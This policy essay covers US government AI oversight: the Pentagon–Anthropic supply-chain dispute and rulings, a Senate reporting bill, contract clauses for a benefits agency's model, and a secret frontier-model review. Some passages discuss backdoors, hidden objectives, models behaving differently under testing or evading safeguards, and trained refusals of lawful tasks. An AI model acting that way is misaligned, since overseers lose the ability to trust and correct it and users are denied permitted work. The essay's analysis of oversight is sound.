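The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every strike. Senior officials must review most weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, before formal development and again before use. The directive also requires realistic testing, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and new tests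 if machine learning changes how the system operates. Autonomous weapons can therefore be lawful under American policy, which became important in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that called for the newest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release. It described responsible AI as using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and it required contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use". A contract can remove a supplier's terms of use, but it does not change refusals that the supplier has trained into the weights. The 30-day target also leaves little time for testing, since a month-long trial like the housing agency's would use up all of it.

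*Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Pentagon oversees its use of AI. By February 2026 the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI, including target recognition and AI agents. Its Chief Digital and AI Officer sets policy on responsible AI, while the military services and defence agencies carry out most of it. GAO found problems with staffing and cooperation. It recommended that the officer define roles in the forum where these bodies discuss responsible AI, decide how often the forum meets, and address the staff shortage. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to act on GAO's earlier recommendations.

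The office overseeing responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Three people each working 1,700 hours a year could spend about 13 hours a year on each of the 378 uses. They do not have to review every use themselves, but they would have little time to check what the services had done.

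The officer reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025 and now reports to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael therefore supervises the policy on responsible AI while also being in charge of speeding up research. He was also the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic.

### Two prohibited uses

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude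 and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which existed only in the contract.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which concerned autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. The Pentagon replied that it already had to follow the law and that no supplier should have a veto over military decisions.

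Two episodes added to the mistrust. Michael later said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to depart from one of the limits. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports in the court record that identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

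On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use an emergency production law to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and ordered military contractors to end all business with the company.

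Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws. Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, and that the model was a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. On 4 March, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because one of the laws can be challenged only in the federal appeals court in Washington. The district court in California suspended one designation on 26 March. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the parallel designation while it considered the case.

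### The claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off

Anthropic denied that it could interfere with a model already in use. Its head of public sector work, Thiyagu Ramasamy, testified that the company delivers the model to the Pentagon or a contractor and afterwards cannot access, alter or shut it down. He said the weights do not change by themselves and any new version must completely replace the old one. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each version before approving it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. In an April filing, the company told the appeals court that it had no "kill switch", Axios' *Anthropic* reported.

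The government offered no evidence against this, and its account changed. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually told the California court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it.

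This claim instead concerns what a supplier puts into a model's weights. The same worry applies to Chinese models that a government runs on its own computers. A supplier can greatly influence a model's behaviour through its weights, even with no connection to the running model.

Anthropic openly trains some restrictions into Claude, including a refusal to help make biological or chemical weapons. It also trains the model to follow broad principles, such as respect for privacy. The government's example of what could go wrong is from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. But the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

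### The August and September rulings

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The law at issue, Section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering secret acts, not open disagreement over a contract. The government had accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and many suppliers could hide something in an update. Anthropic differed only in that the Pentagon did not trust it, and Lin found no reasonable basis for suspecting the company of sabotage.

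Lin also found serious procedural faults. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it instead, while negotiating with Anthropic. Nothing in the record showed that Hegseth had considered less drastic measures, as the law requires. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to use another supplier.

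A month later, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. It applied a 2018 law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to deny, disrupt or manipulate its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for seeing such a risk. He pointed to the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, government tasks that Claude had refused, and the dispute over the overseas operation.

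Bot Mutiny quotes more of the majority's reasoning. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but in their view the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In response to the point about a kill switch, they noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". The Pentagon could therefore reject a version it distrusted, but it would then fall behind as other models improved. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could exclude Claude altogether instead of examining every possible use of it.

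Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deliberate subversion and deception because it appears in a list with sabotage and malicious functions. On her reading, it would not cover a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

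The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the courts could reach different results on the designations without contradicting each other. But they disagreed about free speech. In a long extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority relied on timing. The majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused the contract term. Lin thought the timing pointed to retaliation, because the measures came the day after Amodei's public statement.

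The timing does not show whether the Pentagon was responding to the refusal or the criticism, since Amodei's statement was both. Michael's memorandum is better evidence. It says that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and grew further when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. That supports Lin's finding that the criticism played a part, but it does not show what the Pentagon would have done if Anthropic had refused in private.

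### What evidence could have settled it

The government's case combined several claims that call for different kinds of evidence.

| Claim about Anthropic | What could test it |
|---|---|
| It could disable or alter Claude during an operation | Network connections, administrator accounts and logs, plus repeated hashes of the weights |
| Its training would make Claude refuse lawful military tasks | The refusal rate of the version in use, on a representative set of tasks |
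| It might secretly alter the next version | Access to the training process and records, and comparison with earlier weights |
| Its contract gave it a veto | The contract, and notes of the December meeting |

The Pentagon was well placed to check the claim about remote access. Claude ran on the Pentagon's own systems or those of its contractors, so an inspector could have looked for any way for Anthropic to reach the model. The government stopped defending the claim, which strongly suggests that Anthropic was right.

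On trained refusals, the government had a legitimate concern. Even if testers gave Claude Gov 3,000 representative requests and it refused none, its true refusal rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. If each step carried that risk independently, an agent would meet at least one refusal in about 18 per cent of tasks with 200 steps:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

A commander could reasonably consider that too high. Such a test would still have been much better evidence than the CDC episode, which involved a different version, and it would have allowed a comparison with other suppliers. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified networks for lawful operations. Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so replacing Claude would not by itself remove the problem.

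Tests cannot rule out secret alteration, because a skilled developer can hide a backdoor from them, but this is true of every supplier. Signing the contract would not have prevented sabotage, because a company willing to sabotage its model could also sign in bad faith. Lin made a similar point, which is hard to answer if the Pentagon's real fear was sabotage. The Pentagon's objection makes more sense as a dispute about authority.

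AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in the appeals court, makes the best argument for the Pentagon on this question. It says that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. Anthropic could not enforce its terms technically, but it could threaten legal action or withhold the next version, and a military that relied on Claude would have to take that seriously. That leverage is a good reason to choose another supplier, or to insist on the right to keep using the weights after a contract ends, but a weaker reason to tell other contractors what they may use.

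Critics of the appeals ruling worry about how far it reaches. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in court, says the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind. All developers shape their models through training, so if motive does not matter, the law could seemingly reach any of them.

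Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

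### The Senate reporting bill

A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would give the Pentagon more information about its suppliers. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would apply mainly to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would have to report who can access their models' weights and training, what security measures they use, and any known theft or sabotage. They would also have to report cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took worrying actions without being asked.

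Under the bill, companies would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovery. They would have to report serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that these were material. At least every 90 days, they would also have to confirm that their information was still accurate and complete. The Pentagon would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the detailed rules.

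Reports on who can alter a model during training would be directly relevant to the fear of secret changes, and they would cover every large supplier rather than just one in a dispute with the government. A dishonest company could still lie, but it would have to lie repeatedly and in writing. The bill would not give the Pentagon the model's weights or the right to inspect them.

The seven-day limit runs only from when somebody recognises that a problem is material, so a report can still come long after the problem begins. If the seven days had started when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, a report could have arrived as late as 27 July, about two months after the first signs of trouble.

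The bill was still a proposal when Vincent reported on it on 8 October. If Congress does not pass it, alone or as part of a larger law, before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

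## What could a government require now?

A government can require information from its suppliers without a new law by writing the requirement into its contracts. But if a contract required a system to be interpretable, neither the supplier nor the agency could show whether it complied, because there is no agreed way to measure interpretability. For example, the housing agency's nine-number model is interpretable in the sense that a clerk can do the arithmetic, but not in the sense that an official can justify every distinction it makes.

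### Requirements that an inspector can check

*Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing this condition with a list of records that the developer must keep. Its simplest example is a model that fits a straight line to data. The developer must save the training data, the test data, the steps for cleaning them and the formula of the line. To check that these records were enough, the researchers repeated the work in a spreadsheet. They removed empty entries, rescaled the input, fitted a line and got the same formula.

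An inspector could do much the same with the nine-number model. The researchers' fuller list of records includes who labelled each training case and when, which might lead the agency to the reviewers who had avoided claimants with four or more employers. But the records could all be in order without anyone noticing how the model treats claimants with three employers. When a model is too complex to reproduce this way, Vonderhaar and colleagues want the developer to store counterfactual explanations as well. The inspector confirms that these are on file, which shows that somebody could study the model but not that anybody understands it.

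Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, took two checklists for public purchasing, Canada's directive and a guide from the World Economic Forum, and asked which technical criteria an expert could check. Some criteria were easy to check. Once an agency has chosen a measure, such as the share of claims flagged in each group, software can monitor it and raise an alarm when it changes. Other criteria need more research. For example, an expert can measure how often two people disagree when they label traffic photographs, but cannot say what that level of disagreement means for a self-driving car trained on those photographs.

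Some criteria only look technical. A health algorithm may predict the cost of care without bias and still underestimate how ill minority patients are, because people with less access to care spend less on it. The housing agency's data have a similar weakness, since they record only the overpayments that reviewers found. An inspector could examine every weight in the model without discovering this weakness. Shen and colleagues also assumed there would be enough qualified experts to do the checking, which many agencies cannot count on.

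### Five clauses for the agency

The agency could put five clauses into its contract for the letter-reading model.

| Clause | Could a supplier meet it? | How would an inspector check? |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer comes from the approved weights, settings and instructions, and the supplier keeps that version running for 90 days after it offers a new one | Yes | Compare hashes, ask for attestation, or rerun a sample of answers on a trusted copy |
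| Auditors may inspect the weights and activations, train a copy further, and compare it with the previous version | Yes, if it is willing | Confirm that the audited copy has the same hash as the one in service |
| The model misreads no more than 2 per cent of letters | Yes | Have staff read a random sample and count the mistakes |
| With each "review", the supplier names a change to the letter that would have led to "pass" | Usually | Make the change and run the letter again |
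| The supplier proves that the model has no hidden objective | No | No known method |

The first clause has to list hashes because a supplier can sell several versions under one product name.

Suppliers of closed models may resist the second clause because their weights are valuable. The agency could offer to send its auditors to a secure room on the supplier's premises. It could also point out that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls on 30 September 2026. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. If the agency copied the commitment into a contract, it could at least sue a supplier that broke it.

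The third clause needs a rule for deciding when the supplier has broken it. A model that misreads exactly 2 per cent of letters will misread 20 in a random sample of 1,000 on average, but often a few more. If the agency rejected any model that made 28 or more mistakes, a model that just meets the limit would fail about one test in 20, but a model that misreads 3 per cent would pass one in three. If the agency tested 4,000 letters and rejected the model at 96 mistakes, the worse model would pass only about one test in 100. At a minute per letter, the larger test would take staff about 67 hours.

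The agency should also set error limits for particular groups. At 200,000 letters a year, a 2 per cent error rate allows 4,000 mistakes, so the supplier could keep its promise and still get all 2,000 letters from people in temporary accommodation wrong.

A fourth clause could require the supplier to name a change to each letter that would alter the result. An inspector can test such a change, whereas a requirement to give reasons would be useless because any language model can write a plausible sentence. If the inspector tries 200 of the named changes and the result changes in 190, the supplier's statements were right 95 per cent of the time. A supplier can raise that figure by testing each change before reporting it, and may have to say that it found none for some letters. It could still pick the most innocent-looking change, so the inspector should try others too, especially to names and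 spelling. The official who decides the claim must still give the legal reasons.

Nobody can meet the fifth clause, because neither tests nor audits can rule out a hidden objective, and nobody has defined the term precisely enough for a formal proof. The clause would also do harm by driving away careful suppliers while careless ones might still sign. The agency could instead require the supplier to report what its own audits found and how many planted flaws the same auditors caught. It could also require the supplier to report worrying behaviour within seven days, as the Senate bill would for large military suppliers. The agency would still have to limit what the model can do, in case a problem has gone unnoticed.

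### Should opaque models decide anything?

Some people think that no set of clauses is enough when someone could lose their home because of a decision. Rudin would forbid unreadable models for such decisions when a readable one performs as well. The best argument for a ban is that people can dispute a readable rule before it affects anyone, and a claimant can challenge the rule itself as well as its result. Inspection would also be easier, since an inspector can see within minutes whether a system consists of a few rules. However, a ban on every unreadable model would rule out the letter-reading model, which has no readable equivalent.

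Others would accept an opaque model if its results are good. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it worked, because trials showed that it helped. If the agency's staff misread 4 per cent of letters and the model misreads 2 per cent, refusing the model because nobody can explain it would lead to 4,000 more mistakes a year. Supporters can fairly ask why claimants should suffer those mistakes for a principle. But a model, unlike a drug, might behave differently when it is being tested. A claimant who wants to know why the model picked her letter also cannot find out from its average results.

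A safety case is a written argument, based on several kinds of evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The supplier or agency must make the argument, and an independent reviewer looks for flaws in it. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. The main advantage is that whoever wants to use the system has to show that it is safe, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous.

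The agency might argue that no claimant will lose benefits because the model misread a letter. That could depend on five claims: the approved version is running, the model can only mark letters, a person decides every case, reviewers correct wrong marks, and somebody can stop the system. If the agency is 95 per cent sure of each, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only 77 per cent:

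0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Writing the argument down makes such weak points easier to find, but only if the reviewer looks for them. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

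### Paying for research first

A government could also fund interpretability research now and require interpretable systems once they are available. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* makes three such proposals. The US government would name interpretability a "strategic priority" in its research plan and fund it through grants, prizes and tax credits. Agencies would sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups to look for and repair weaknesses in high-stakes systems. Government buyers would prefer more interpretable systems, and might count poor understanding of a system as part of its cost.

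Suppose the housing agency has one bid of 1 million euros for an opaque model and another of 1.1 million for a model that auditors can partly read. The second bid wins if the agency adds 150,000 euros to the first for the risk of not understanding the model, but loses if it adds only 50,000. The result depends on a figure that nobody knows how to calculate. The Federation accepts that ranking systems by interpretability is currently difficult, and hopes that its first two proposals will make it easier. Until then, the agency would do better to give credit for specific things, such as white-box access or a good score on planted flaws.

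The case for funding research first is that a premature requirement produces paperwork instead of understanding. The main objection is that agencies are buying models today, and the Federation cites a 2025 forecast that it could take 5 to 10 years to understand them reliably.

American policy has gone partly in this direction. Companies and campaign groups advised the White House before it wrote its AI Action Plan. According to Just Security, Anthropic wanted the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, while the Center for Democracy and Technology warned against wasting public money on "snake oil". In the plan, published in July 2025, the White House acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and recommended a research programme on interpretability and control, led by DARPA. Only Congress can provide money for such a plan.

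Two other parts of the plan had quick results. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models, and the White House budget office wrote purchasing rules on neutral language models. Then in June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises. Agencies must ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", a list that does not include interpretability. These qualities are easier to turn into requirements than interpretability is, because an official can test whether a system obeys an instruction or stops on command, though officials still have to decide how reliable a system must be.

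### Using AI to inspect government

All these positions treat AI as the thing that needs explaining, but the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) that AI could also make government easier to understand. He describes a trap much older than AI. Governments need experts to handle complicated problems, but courts, legislators and the public struggle to follow what the experts do. Judges and legislators have responded by demanding more records and procedures, which are themselves hard to follow. For example, the US environmental agency took three years to change one number, its limit on fine particles in the air. It had to process 700,000 comments, and the official explanation ran to 200 pages.

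Caputo thinks AI could help an overseer search such a record, translate the technical parts and find the assumptions the result depends on. He also proposes three legal changes. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. They would have to go through a new public procedure when an update changes a system so much that it amounts to a new rule. Courts would defer to an agency because it had audited its system to a set standard, and no longer simply because of its expertise.

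The housing agency example offers some support for his view. The agency can easily test whether changing the name at the top of a letter changes its model's output, but an official who has read the letter cannot forget it and judge it afresh. The agency can also keep the exact version of the model used for a decision, whereas officials retire and change their minds.

The proposal on updates is harder to apply than it looks, because a test for "material" change has to cover groups as well as totals. If a new version of the letter-reading model disagrees with the old one on only 50 of 16,700 letters, but all 50 come from people in temporary accommodation, the agency has in effect adopted a new policy towards them.

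Overseers may also rely on AI summaries as uncritically as reviewers rely on AI flags. A court that used the same company's model as the agency might miss the same problems. Caputo says the basic arrangement could work with current systems, but would need testing and legal safeguards for each field. He considers it speculative that interpretability might one day let courts verify an agency's reasoning directly. His dossier would be useful even if none of the rest happened, because a common format would make government uses of AI much easier to compare. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses in their inventory for 2025, 445 of them high-impact.

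### The unpublished American framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which ordered a government review of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. The government has kept most of the rules secret. Developers can choose to give it up to 30 days with a new model before other "trusted partners" receive it. The government uses a classified process to decide which models are covered, based on their ability to carry out or defend against cyberattacks.

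Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from five Democratic U.S. senators, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it had to disable both models for everyone within hours. The department allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. If the housing agency had rented Fable 5, its staff would have had to read about 9,600 letters over 12 working days. No contract with Anthropic could have prevented the shutdown, which is a good reason to have another model ready.

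OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, saying the government had requested this. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the review is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The order rules out reading its review as a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service raises the opposite worry, that companies might decline to take part and leave gaps. Outsiders cannot tell which problem is worse without the text.

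An unnamed official told reporters on 3 August that the White House AI framework was complete. The official said it was unclassified, but that this did not mean the White House would "broadcast" its unclassified documents "to everyone". *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that selected technology companies had received a preview, while smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

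| Question | What outsiders know | What they do not know |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those with advanced cyber abilities | The threshold, which is classified |
| What do developers provide? | Up to 30 days of early access | The terms, and which companies have agreed |
| Who else gets early access? | "Trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies | Their names and how the government picks them |
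| What is the legal basis? | Commerce used export controls in June | The basis for the framework itself |
| Can a developer appeal? | Nothing public | Whether any procedure exists |

Outsiders can learn a little more by comparing when companies announce models with when they release them, or by reading what the companies say about delays. They could learn much more from the documents that Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) seeks under freedom of information law. The organisation sued four agencies on 1 September for the framework's text, the names of its participants and the criteria for access, but did not ask for the classified benchmarks.

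There is a reasonable case for keeping those benchmarks secret, since a developer could train a model to pass tests it had seen, and an attacker could learn which abilities the government fears. That argument does not easily extend to the rules on deadlines, access and appeals. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), signed by 28 organisations from the left and right, accepts that some parts of the framework may need to stay confidential but asks for its standards, structure and operating details to be made public. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a public threshold for computing power or ability, so that developers at least know whether the review applies to them.

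A second proposal from the Federation of American Scientists is about who checks the models. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. Independent assessment would take more time and money, but it would let somebody outside the agency catch its mistakes without making the tests public.

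Publication would help a benefits agency less than it would help developers and Congress because, as far as the order shows, the review is about hacking and national security. A model could pass it and still misread every letter from someone in temporary accommodation, so the agency would have to run its own tests either way.
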